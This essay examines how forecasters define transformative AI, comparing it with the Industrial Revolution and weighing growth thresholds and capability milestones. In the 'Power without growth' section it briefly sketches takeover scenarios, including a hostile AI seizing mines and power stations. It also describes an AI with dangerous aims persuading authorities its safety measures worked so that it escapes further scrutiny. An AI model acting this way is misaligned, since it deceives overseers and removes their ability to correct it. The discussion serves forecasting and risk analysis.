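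National accounts give other starting dates. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, then one acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and another after it. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, traces the breakthrough back through episodes of growth in the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the population was falling.

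Steam power contributed to growth too late to support the traditional date of the Industrial Revolution. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) estimated that stationary engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly growth of output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–1850 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–1870, about a century after Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more horsepower than water did. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as better-placed factories, but earlier studies had found these negligible before 1850. An economist in 1830 would have found almost no evidence in the growth figures that steam had precipitated a transition.

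Some historians think the change was too slow to be called a revolution. Rondo Cameron called "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer in 1982. Deane herself wrote in 1996, in a passage that Wrigley quotes, that the results so far pointed tentatively to "an evolutionary rather than a revolutionary development". *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, opens with the claim that the gradualists won the debate two decades ago. They did win the argument about growth rates before 1830, but whether a slow change can still be a revolution depends on how much it changed in the end, which growth rates over seventy years can't show.

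The end date is also uncertain. Historians commonly choose 1830, 1840 or around mid-century, but productivity growth and the contribution of steam both peaked after 1850. The conventional dates therefore leave out the years when the economy changed fastest.

### The break in well-being and power

Over a longer period, the Industrial Revolution looks enormous. In 2017, Muehlhauser compiled six measures: life expectancy, GDP per person, freedom from extreme poverty, energy use per person, military power, and the share of people living in a democracy. All six climb steeply after the Industrial Revolution on his chart for Open Philanthropy.

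*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* plots average GDP and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onwards on a logarithmic scale. Steady growth makes a straight line on this scale, whereas on an ordinary scale it looks flat for centuries and then shoots upwards. An upward bend on the logarithmic scale therefore means that the growth rate has risen. Both lines bend sharply upwards around the Industrial Revolution.

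The sharp bend is compatible with the slow growth in Britain. A century is only about a fortieth of a 4,000-year chart, so a change that took three generations looks abrupt. Small differences in growth rates also compound. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts the growth of British output per head at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870. Over 170 years, income rises by a quarter at the lower rate and more than doubles at the higher one.

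Muehlhauser's measures show convincingly that life after the Industrial Revolution was unlike life before it, but they are weaker evidence of how much the Industrial Revolution itself caused the change. Vaccines, sewers and campaigns for the vote contributed greatly to longer lives and democracy, and crediting those gains to the Industrial Revolution requires counting much of what followed as part of it.

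He also suggested in a footnote that the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, even though most of it came later. He meant Open Philanthropy's forecast for AI in the same way. The organisation thought there was a decent chance that developments in the next few decades would more or less lock in a change on this scale, but it didn't necessarily expect the change to be complete by then. This reading makes the forecast easier to defend but much harder to check. Even in 1817, seven years after the suggested date, David Ricardo was still arguing that the limited supply of land would permanently depress both wages and profits.

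### Growth modes or a single accelerating curve

Robin Hanson thinks the Industrial Revolution was a separate event, though some economists doubt this. He divides history into growth modes, and within each mode the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The economy took around 250,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 900 years among farmers and 15 years in industrial societies. On this reading, agriculture and industry each began a new mode, and it makes sense to ask whether AI will begin another.

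Michael Kremer proposed a smoother history in 1993. More people have more ideas, and for most of history better technology fed more people, so growth should speed up as the world gets larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

(1/Y) × dY/dt = cY

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. In work for Open Philanthropy in 2020, David Roodman fitted a version of the model with random shocks to estimates of world output. His median date for output to become infinite was 2047. Output cannot become infinite, so the curve has to fail at some point. If Kremer and Roodman are right about the past, the Industrial Revolution was a period of fast growth within one long acceleration, and a "comparable transition"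 has no natural beginning or end.

World output growth slowed from about 4.9% a year in 1950–1973 to 3.0% in 1973–1998, according to Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known estimates. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with the accelerating curve, in which the growth rate rises over time.

Good data on the distant past might decide between the two readings, but Ben Garfinkel, who examined the argument in 2020, objected that most figures for the centuries before about 1500 are closer to guesses than to data, and the shape of the curve depends heavily on them. Even England's unusually good records don't settle the matter. Estimated productivity there is flat until 1600 and then starts to grow, which looks like the beginning of a new mode. But Bouscasse and colleagues note that the very slow growth implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200–1500 is within their margin of uncertainty.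 The theories differ on whether growth in those centuries was zero or very slow, and the wage data can't distinguish the two. England is also a single country, which historians study closely because it industrialised first.

### What "comparable" could mean

Requiring an AI transition to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution could mean three very different things. The transition might have to change living standards by a similar total amount, multiply the growth rate by a similar factor, or be a lasting change of regime.

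The threshold is low if it means the total change in living standards within the Industrial Revolution's conventional dates. Estimates by Broadberry and colleagues imply that British output per head rose by about 40% from 1760 to 1840. On Crafts's figures, British output per hour more than doubled between 1950 and 1973, yet nobody considers that period a larger event than the Industrial Revolution. The threshold matches the size people have in mind only if it includes all growth up to the present, a more than tenfold rise in British output per head. It might then take a century or two to confirm that AI had done the same.

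The multiplication of the growth rate depends almost entirely on the baseline. Broadberry's rates for output per head before and after 1700 differ by a factor of almost four. Hanson's doubling times for farming and industry differ by a factor of 60. If AI multiplied today's growth by four, the world economy would grow by about 12% a year. If it shortened a 15-year doubling time by a factor of 60, the economy would double every three months. The definition in terms of the Industrial Revolution permits either, and a forecaster who thinks the first quite likely may reasonably consider the second absurd. (The numerical thresholds that forecasters later proposed for AI generally fall between them.)

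A lasting change of regime is a change in what limits growth, so growth need not be fast at first. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the historian Joel Mokyr, who compares the Industrial Revolution to a phase transition, after which the system follows different dynamics. Wrigley explains that before coal, people got nearly all their food, fuel and raw materials from plants and animals, and so from the land. Growth made further growth harder, because a field that grew wood for an ironworks could not also feed the ironworkers. Photosynthesis could give the United Kingdom the equivalent of at most 40 million tons of coal a year, much of which people could never have used. By the early nineteenth century, British miners were digging more than 20 million tons of coal a year. Coal had stored sunlight over millions of years, and steam engines turned its heat into motion.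 Together they removed this limit, which every earlier economy had eventually reached.

 

A lasting change of regime is the most faithful reading of Karnofsky's words, since he chose the two revolutions for their permanence, but it is also the hardest to judge at the time. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic had free markets, productive farms, a third of its people in towns and cities, and plentiful peat for fuel. A panel of experts in 1670 might well have concluded that it had entered a new regime, but its growth slowed towards the end of the century. England followed a similar path about a hundred years later, and Adam Smith saw no sign that it would end differently, because the coal and engines that made the difference still had little effect.

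### The computer-age objection

A reader of Karnofsky's 2021 series on forecasting transformative AI objected in a comment that existing software might already meet the definition. By the reader's figures, the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, the computer age. During the later period, the Soviet Union also fell, China rose, and the United Nations and the European Union were founded. If the earlier period sets the standard for a profound effect on the world's trajectory, the later one seems to exceed it easily.

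The figures correspond to growth of 1.4% and 4.3% a year, and both look too high. Maddison's averages for world output are about 0.3% a year for 1500–1820, 0.9% for 1820–1870 and 1.9% for 1913–1950, followed by the two post-war rates given above. If these rates are applied to the reader's periods, with 3% growth assumed after 1998, the world economy grew by a factor of about 1.5 in 1760–1840 (0.5% a year) and about 15 in 1940–2020 (3.4% a year). Threefold growth is roughly right for Britain alone, whose output rose by a factor of 3.2 on Crafts's rates. The comment relies at least partly on estimates by Bradford DeLong, who allows for the value of new kinds of goods and so finds faster growth.

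The correction halves both numbers, but the objection still stands. World population more than tripled between 1940 and 2020, but output grew fifteenfold, so output per head still rose more than fourfold, compared with 40% in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. If "comparable" refers to the total change in living standards between two dates, the computer age qualifies.

It does less well on the growth rate. World growth was fastest in 1950–1973, when few firms owned a computer, and it slowed as software spread. British growth followed the same pattern, falling from 3.4% a year in 1950–1973 to 2.0% in 1973–1995. This timing makes software an unlikely cause of the post-war boom. The reader accepted that software was only one of several causes of growth since 1940, but thought it was a necessary and even a major one.

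However, anyone who dismisses computers because they didn't dominate growth would also have to deny that steam precipitated the Industrial Revolution. Crafts calculates that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker in 1974–1990, compared with the 0.38 points that steam added in Britain at its peak. He reckons that the method of pricing computers exaggerates the difference, but that their contribution was still larger.

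Karnofsky agreed that the definition was vague, and said he wouldn't simply hand it to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He still thought it pointed at something important, and he had not seen a better way to do so. He preferred a longer definition from a technical report, which acknowledges in a footnote that AI could be transformative without producing the specified GDP growth, and he believed most people could get a good idea of what it meant. The reader disagreed, and asked why anyone should forecast when transformative AI will arrive if the concept is too vague for anyone to tell whether a forecast was right.

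Karnofsky's reply doesn't explain why computers fall short. A change of regime would explain it, because economic growth was already self-sustaining in 1940 and computers did not remove a limit comparable to the supply of land. But a forecaster who gives this answer can't expect to know promptly whether such a change has happened. Smith and Ricardo, who were among the best economists of their time, did not notice the change of regime even though they lived in Britain while it was happening.

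## Definitions by economic growth

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. She defined transformative AI as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, and Karnofsky preferred it to his own shorter one.

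A threshold of ten times the earlier growth rate at least resolves the computer-age objection. World economic growth never came near that rate after 1940, so computers don't meet the threshold, however much they changed daily life.

### Tenfold growth, if people use the software

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Cotra said transformative AI would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25 years as it did then. It could be one program or a set of programs, so no single system has to do everything.

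The assumption about use makes this a definition of what software *could* do, like Epoch's "if deployed widely", so slow adoption doesn't delay the date. But if firms adopt the software slowly and growth stays at 3%, a judge has to estimate how fast the economy would have grown under the assumed use. Howard's clairvoyant couldn't settle the question by looking at the future, because that growth would never happen.

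The word "profitable" limits the assumption. If a system as good as a leading scientist costs a million dollars a day to run, few firms will gain from using it, and it probably doesn't qualify until the price falls. It is less clear whether legal limits count. A hospital that would lose its licence for letting software prescribe drugs can't profit from doing so, which suggests leaving most of medicine out of the calculation. A more generous reading includes what the software could do without such rules. The two readings could give very different growth rates for the same program.

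For her forecast, Cotra used a more concrete stand-in for the growth definition. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one model that would be transformative if people ran copies of it everywhere, and then when a developer could afford that much. She believed a virtual worker would be good enough, meaning a model that could do remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person.

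The tenfold figure therefore had little effect on the forecast. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, Cotra would probably have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition. Most of those estimates start from the human brain, so she was mainly forecasting when a machine roughly as capable as a person would arrive. Her forecast is also a forecast of tenfold faster growth only if such a machine would speed up the economy that much, which economists dispute.

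A footnote in her report allows that AI could be transformative without making GDP grow as described. This is sensible, since AI might remake the world while growth stayed at 3%. Tenfold growth is therefore sufficient for AI to count as transformative but not necessary, so its absence wouldn't show that transformative AI hasn't arrived.

In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson writes that his colleague Cotra uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, to grow by about 20–30% a year. Under this wording, the growth has to happen, so software that nobody has put to use no longer qualifies.

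### Growth rates and doubling times

At a steady growth rate g, an economy doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

with g written as a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 15% it doubles in 5 years, and at 30% in 2.6. On the International Monetary Fund's figures, the world economy has recently grown by a little over 3% a year.

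"Ten times faster" can mean ten times the annual growth rate or one-tenth of the doubling time, which are slightly different. Cotra's 25-year doubling time corresponds to growth of 2.8% a year. Ten times that rate is 28%, at which the economy doubles in 2.8 years. To double in two and a half years, it has to grow by 32% a year.

The choice of baseline makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* considers growth about ten times as fast as in today's most advanced economies. If those economies grow by 2% a year, the threshold is 20%. Another forecaster could also write "tenfold" but start from a baseline of 3%, and so require growth of 30%.

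The figure of ten also comes from history. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, said on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) that the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate of output perhaps tenfold or slightly more. Maddison's figures for world growth before 1820 and after 1973 fit this, but the rise took well over a century. Britain's growth of 1–2% a year between 1760 and 1840 was below every annual threshold that forecasters have proposed for AI.

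These tests are based on the Industrial Revolution's change in the growth rate, not the rate itself. Looking for a change makes sense because Muehlhauser found that many measures of well-being changed direction decades before people's lives had become very different. But a threshold of 15% or 30% detects only a very sharp change. If AI raised world growth steadily from 3% to 30% over two centuries, a transformation about as fast as the Industrial Revolution, growth would not reach 15% for almost 90 years.

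### Thresholds that published statistics can settle

Some definitions drop Cotra's assumption about use and rely on published economic figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters worked on questions about catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the follow-up survey defined transformative AI without mentioning AI, as any scenario in which global real GDP in a year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any full earlier year.

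Comparing output with the highest earlier year avoids a problem with a plain growth rate, which can make a recovery look like a boom. If a war cuts world output from 100 to 70 and it returns to 100 a year later, the economy has grown by 43% but has only regained its old peak, so it does not pass the survey's test. The same rule can delay the date at which the test is passed if AI itself causes a crash. If output falls from 100 to 60 and then grows by 30% a year, it reaches 78, 101 and then 132, and passes the test only in the third year of growth.

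A stricter version sets the threshold at 130%, which requires growth of 30% a year. Davidson calls this rate explosive growth in an article for Open Philanthropy. Either version requires fast growth in most of the world. If countries that produce a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year and the rest by 3%, world growth would be just under 10%. AI could therefore completely change the United States without meeting either version of the definition.

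The survey defined AGI separately, to include both cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour and AI that powers a comparably profound transformation, "in economic terms or otherwise". This is much closer to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI than the survey's own definition of transformative AI is, so anyone comparing these forecasts with others has to compare the wording of the definitions rather than the terms.

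Another Metaculus question, *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?*, uses energy consumption instead of economic output. A factory needs power regardless of who owns it or what it makes, even if it never sells anything to a human. Energy use could therefore reveal a vast industrial expansion not captured in GDP figures.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth to define how gradually AI would arrive. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's "slow takeoff" means that the world economy doubles within four years before it starts its first doubling within one year. These doublings correspond to annual growth rates of 19% and 100%. Even the slower rate exceeds the survey's threshold for transformative AI.

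*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) bases its definition on productivity growth instead. In a blog post about the paper, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the threshold as at least three to five times the historical rate. This is lower than a threshold of tenfold growth of output, but how much lower depends on the baseline and on how much new capital the productivity growth leads to.

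Suppose the measure is total factor productivity and its historical rate is 1% a year, so that the threshold is 3–5%. When productivity rises, firms also invest more, and in the standard growth model output per worker eventually grows at

growth of total factor productivity ÷ (1 − α)

where α is again the share of profits in national income. With a share of 0.4, output per worker grows by 5–8% a year, far short of 15% unless the workforce is also expanding very fast. But AI that takes over workers' tasks would probably raise the share of profits. If it rose to 0.8, the same productivity growth would produce growth of 15–25%. The baseline is just as important. Tripling Crafts's estimates for Britain gives a threshold of about 0.6% if the baseline is 1800–1830 and 7.3% if it is 1950–1973.

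The table compares the thresholds, and its last row uses the example with a profit share of 0.4.

| Threshold | Growth it requires | Doubling time at that rate | Does AI have to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: tenfold growth, if people use the software wherever it pays | 28–32% a year | 2.5–2.8 years | Yes |
| World output at 130% of any earlier year | 30% | 2.6 years | No |
| World output at 115% of any earlier year | 15% | 5 years | No |
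| World energy use at 130% of any earlier year | 30%, in energy use | 2.6 years | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: productivity growth 3–5 times the historical rate | 5–8%, in output per worker | 9–14 years | Yes |

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek have not kept to one definition. At a conference in September 2025, they asked contributors to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei that describes what AI can do without specifying a growth rate (*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*). In July 2026, they and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement backed by a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). It said that AI could drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Forbes, 2026). This wording also gives no growth rate,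 perhaps so that people who disagree about 15% or 30% could all sign it.

### Growth with other causes

Three of the thresholds in the table would count growth even if AI contributed nothing to it. Cotra's definition requires software to be the cause, but it gives no rule for attributing growth that has several causes. Suppose growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same. Software might be indispensable to that growth, along with cheap energy, new materials and many other things. Anyone applying the definition would then have to decide whether being indispensable counts as being the cause.

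In practice, a high threshold removes most of this difficulty. Kokotajlo considered whether space mining, fusion power or 3D printing might also greatly speed up world growth, and thought none of them likely to do so within about twenty years. Robots might, but only because of advances in AI. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that any one new technology will raise growth by even one percentage point. If he is right about ordinary technologies, growth of 15% would have very few possible explanations, and most people would know which was correct.

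The argument for attributing growth to AI is much weaker when the threshold is low. If productivity growth tripled from 1% to 3%, better schools, more trade or a recovery from years of poor investment could plausibly explain part of the increase. A definition with a lower threshold, meant to include smaller transformations, therefore requires more work to show that AI caused the growth.

### Goods that GDP misses

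GDP measures output by what people pay for it, so it largely misses free things such as Wikipedia, which is very useful but contributes very little to GDP. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue in the conference volume that the statistics also miss improvements in the quality of personalised services. AI might supply a great deal of both. A free AI tutor as good as the best human teacher could even reduce GDP if parents stopped paying for lessons.

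Goods that become very cheap cause a similar problem. Suppose people spend a tenth of their money on software, and over twenty years AI increases the amount of software a thousandfold while its price falls in proportion, so its share of spending stays the same. Statisticians commonly measure growth one year at a time, weighting each product by its recent share of spending. The quantity of software grows by 41% a year, but with a weight of one tenth it adds only about 4 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. Measured at first-year prices, the economy would grow about a hundredfold over the twenty years, or 26% a year, even if nothing else changed. Whether a thousandfold increase passes the 115% test can therefore depend on which prices are used.

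With the usual method, these gaps mostly lead GDP to understate the change. Measured growth above 15% would therefore still be convincing evidence of an extraordinary change, while growth of 4% would be only weak evidence against one. Coyle and Poquiz propose broader measures of welfare and faster data collection. These would help, but a new measure has no long history, so forecasters would have no historical rate to multiply by ten.

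### Power without growth

If a hostile AI seized mines and power stations for its own purposes, people would have less to buy and sell, and GDP could collapse even during the largest change in human history. The energy threshold is meant to cover this case, because the AI would still need power for whatever it was building.

The energy-use threshold is a clever but incomplete fix. AI could take control without meeting it if the existing power supply were enough for its needs. Cheap, abundant fusion power could meet it without AI. And if AI made production far more energy-efficient, the economy might pass 130% of its earlier peak long before energy use did.

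AI could also change who holds power, or which values guide society, while economic growth stayed ordinary. At 1% a year, the world economy grows less than fivefold in 150 years. In that time, governments might hand their armies, courts and schools to machines one office at a time, until nobody could take them back. Almost everyone would call this a qualitatively different future, yet it would meet none of the growth thresholds. Cotra's footnote allows for such a case, but a question that relies only on world GDP does not.

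Kokotajlo makes the fullest argument of this kind. He is concerned with the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He observes that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI, and that each requires certain AI abilities and would follow them after some delay. The two dates will be close together only if both the abilities and the delays are similar, and he sees no particular reason to expect either.

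He then describes ways in which control could be lost before the economy speeds up. Speeding up the world economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than workers, as well as new factories and products, but one very expensive system might be enough to guide a political faction. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. An AI with dangerous aims might not need to conquer anyone if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

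Under Cotra's assumption about use, the AI that superpowers are hoarding would qualify as transformative, since it would speed up growth if everyone had it. The expensive political adviser still would not, because hardly any business could use it at a profit.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. He thinks much of the world had passed a point of no return by then, well before growth picked up. The example shows that power can shift enormously without fast growth. However, he warns against relying heavily on such analogies and says others may fit better.

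Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of what matters than a precise definition of something else, so he isn't persuaded by the argument that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. A vague definition is reasonable for planning research, but it can't settle a bet between two people who disagree about the date. He also thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than world output. That measure would work only if investors anticipated the change, and it would miss government projects, which have no share price.

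Another objection is that AI has far more ways to be useful than to seize control, so some economic growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of the tasks people now do, and that AI able to do so much might well be able to cause at least one kind of irreversible loss. He doesn't claim to know which would happen first, and concludes only that growth is a noisy guide. His scenarios support this conclusion, but they don't show that growth is a bad test of economic transformation, which somebody worried about wages or pensions may want to forecast.

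### When machines do most of the work

Machines could do most of the world's work without pushing growth above 15%. If every product took 100 hours of labour and AI did 80 of them instantly and for free, moving all the workers to the remaining 20 hours would raise output fivefold. Output would then stop rising, because people would still have to do those 20 hours. If AI did only 50 of the 100 hours, output would double.

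Whether a fivefold rise passes a threshold depends on how quickly it happens. Spread over twenty years, it adds about 8% a year. Combined with ordinary growth of 3%, that makes the economy grow by less than 12% a year, which fails both output tests. Over ten years, the economy grows by about 21% a year, which passes only the 115% test. The rise would have to be faster to pass both, for instance over five years.

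Economists call limits like the remaining 20 hours bottlenecks. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Ben Jones shows that even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and people's willingness to adopt new methods. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that whatever AI improves least might limit production. They compare this with Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with little productivity growth make up a growing share of the economy's costs.

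Laws can also be a bottleneck. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will keep AI from bringing innovation to fields such as housing and medicine, and proposes a separate term for a period when AI tools are very powerful but don't make everybody rich. Cotra's assumption about use covers firms that are slow to adopt AI and, on the generous reading, regulation, but not the time a drug trial or a growing season takes.

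The best argument against permanent bottlenecks concerns *full* automation. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek find across the models they survey that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research. If machines can build and run more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. Automating research would raise growth further, because the machines could also improve themselves.

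This answers Caplan's wider objection, that new technologies raise output once and then growth returns to normal. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* accepts that pattern for systems like GPT-4, which will make many industries more productive without permanently speeding up growth. The fivefold rise in the example is also a one-time gain, because people still do a fifth of the work. If machines did that fifth too, the limit would disappear and the growth rate itself could rise. The last few tasks may matter more for reaching a growth threshold than all the tasks before them, so a forecaster who expects AI to do 95% of jobs by some date can't assume that 30% growth will follow.

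But "dramatically" doesn't specify a growth rate, and a dramatic rise from 3% to 12% would still miss every output threshold in the table. Epoch AI's review of the arguments considers whether regulation, the difficulty of building capable AI or shortages of other inputs could keep growth below the tenfold mark, but it gives no explicit growth rate for each. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, includes the costs of quickly expanding the stock of computers and other capital. These costs matter even after full automation, because power stations and factories still have to be built. Growth might therefore pass 15% some years after machines could do all the work, and 30% even later or never.

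## Definitions by what AI systems can do

Economic growth may lag years behind AI capabilities, so many forecasters predict when AI will gain a particular ability rather than when growth will speed up. Cotra, for example, forecast when AI could serve as a virtual worker.

An AI system's abilities are easier to check than its effects on the world, and probably easier to extrapolate. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, pointed out that nobody has a measure of the "weirdness of the world" that rises steadily enough to extend into the future. He hoped to forecast from underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models, just as a cook can use water's temperature to predict when it will boil, before any bubbles appear.

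A date for an ability says something about transformative AI only if the ability would in fact cause the transition. If a forecaster allows L years for that to happen, then

P(transition by year t + L) ≥ P(ability by year t) × P(transition within L years, given the ability)

Someone who gives the ability a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and a 60% chance of causing a transition within ten years of arriving, should give a transition at least a 30% chance by 2045. The 30% is a minimum because AI might also cause a transition by another route. Forecasters who treat the date of the ability as the date of transformative AI are assuming, often without saying so, that the ability is certain to cause a transition and will do so without delay (L = 0). How reasonable this is depends on the ability.

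### Two lists of tests

Metaculus has two well-known questions that define general AI by a list of tests. The easier list appeared in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, though the site now calls the milestone "weakly general AI". A single system has to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell chatbots from people;
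- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person could easily do all four, according to the question. The harder list belongs to the "first general AI system", a question that has been open since August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market site, gives its wording in full. Here the system has to:

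- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when somebody connects it to suitable robotic hardware and gives it instructions;
- average 90% on a set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting one answer per problem.

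Both questions require a "unified" system, not a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to describe what it sees while it plays the game (on the easier list) or builds the model car (on the harder one). Neither list limits cost.

The harder list doesn't include everything on the easier one. A system could build the Ferrari and fool the judges for two hours without ever learning *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which case the "first general AI system" would arrive before "weakly general AI". Meeting either list also doesn't come close to guaranteeing a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The easier list was written to connect with established benchmarks, and a machine that chats, does school mathematics and plays an old video game might change very little.

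### Milestones defined by human work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the start of 2026, Cotra reported that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. She disagreed because the model couldn't yet do useful things that people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. They were judging the same model, so they disagreed partly about how much work counts as "most".

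The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more specifically, as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of their non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025. Fixing the year is sensible because professionals now use AI themselves, and a machine might never overtake a standard that rose with them. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as exceeding *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

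This AGI might not transform the economy straight away. A law firm that pays a paralegal $40 an hour has little reason to pay $200 an hour for an AGI to do the same work, unless the AGI is much faster or there are no paralegals to hire. The AGI may also fail at a tenth of the tasks in every job, so the firm would have to keep people for those.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines AGI in its briefing *AGI* as AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, including complicated projects that last for months. This requirement rules out a system that can do every separate task in a project but loses track of the whole.

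The definitions in the AI Impacts surveys also cover physical work and require machines to be cheaper than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the 2023 edition. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

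Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. HLMI may be slightly stricter, because some tasks, such as looking after one's own children, belong to no occupation. HLMI and full automation should still arrive at almost the same time, yet respondents put them about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Some respondents may not have thought of physical work until they were asked about occupations, or may have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the instruction.

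*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also uses the initials HLMI, but for *human-level* machine intelligence. In its 2019 survey, machines qualify if they can "collectively" do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This standard is much easier to meet, because machines can fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks, the comparison is with ordinary workers, and there is no mention of cost. Respondents in a second sample of the same survey got the AI Impacts definition, so the initials have two meanings within one study.

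In *AI Timelines*, a written debate, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch forecast when 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote would be automatable. Epoch AI defines remote work as whatever a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection, which includes most bookkeeping but not plumbing. Epoch AI thinks AI might automate much of this work before it automates physical jobs, because general-purpose robots have improved more slowly. If so, the 99% milestone could arrive while people still do jobs such as bricklaying, and physical work would then become a bottleneck that limits growth. Treating the milestone as sufficient for a transition therefore requires assuming either that automating remote work is enough by itself or that AI would soon design good robots.

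### Automating research

The next two milestones concern a small part of the workforce, and they matter because of what those workers produce. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with an "automated coder", an AI that can "fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". It doesn't need to be able to do any other job.

An automated coder is better understood as an early sign of transformative AI than as sufficient for it, because several things have to happen before the economy changes. Faster coding has to speed up AI research, although experiments also need computing power, which the coder doesn't supply. AI then has to acquire research taste, meaning the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, the AI Futures Project calls it a superhuman AI researcher,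 able to make all human AI researchers obsolete. The project's model then moves from research skill to general skill, reaching AI that is as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the project describes this step in the model as very rough. In some simulations, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

It also may not arrive on a recognisable day. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that companies will pass through a spectrum of automation, and that it was unclear which point counts. The reader thought layoffs would be a terrible measure because labour laws affect them, and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with what it pays its software engineers. According to another comment, "virtually all cognitive tasks" means little unless someone specifies how much "virtually" excludes.

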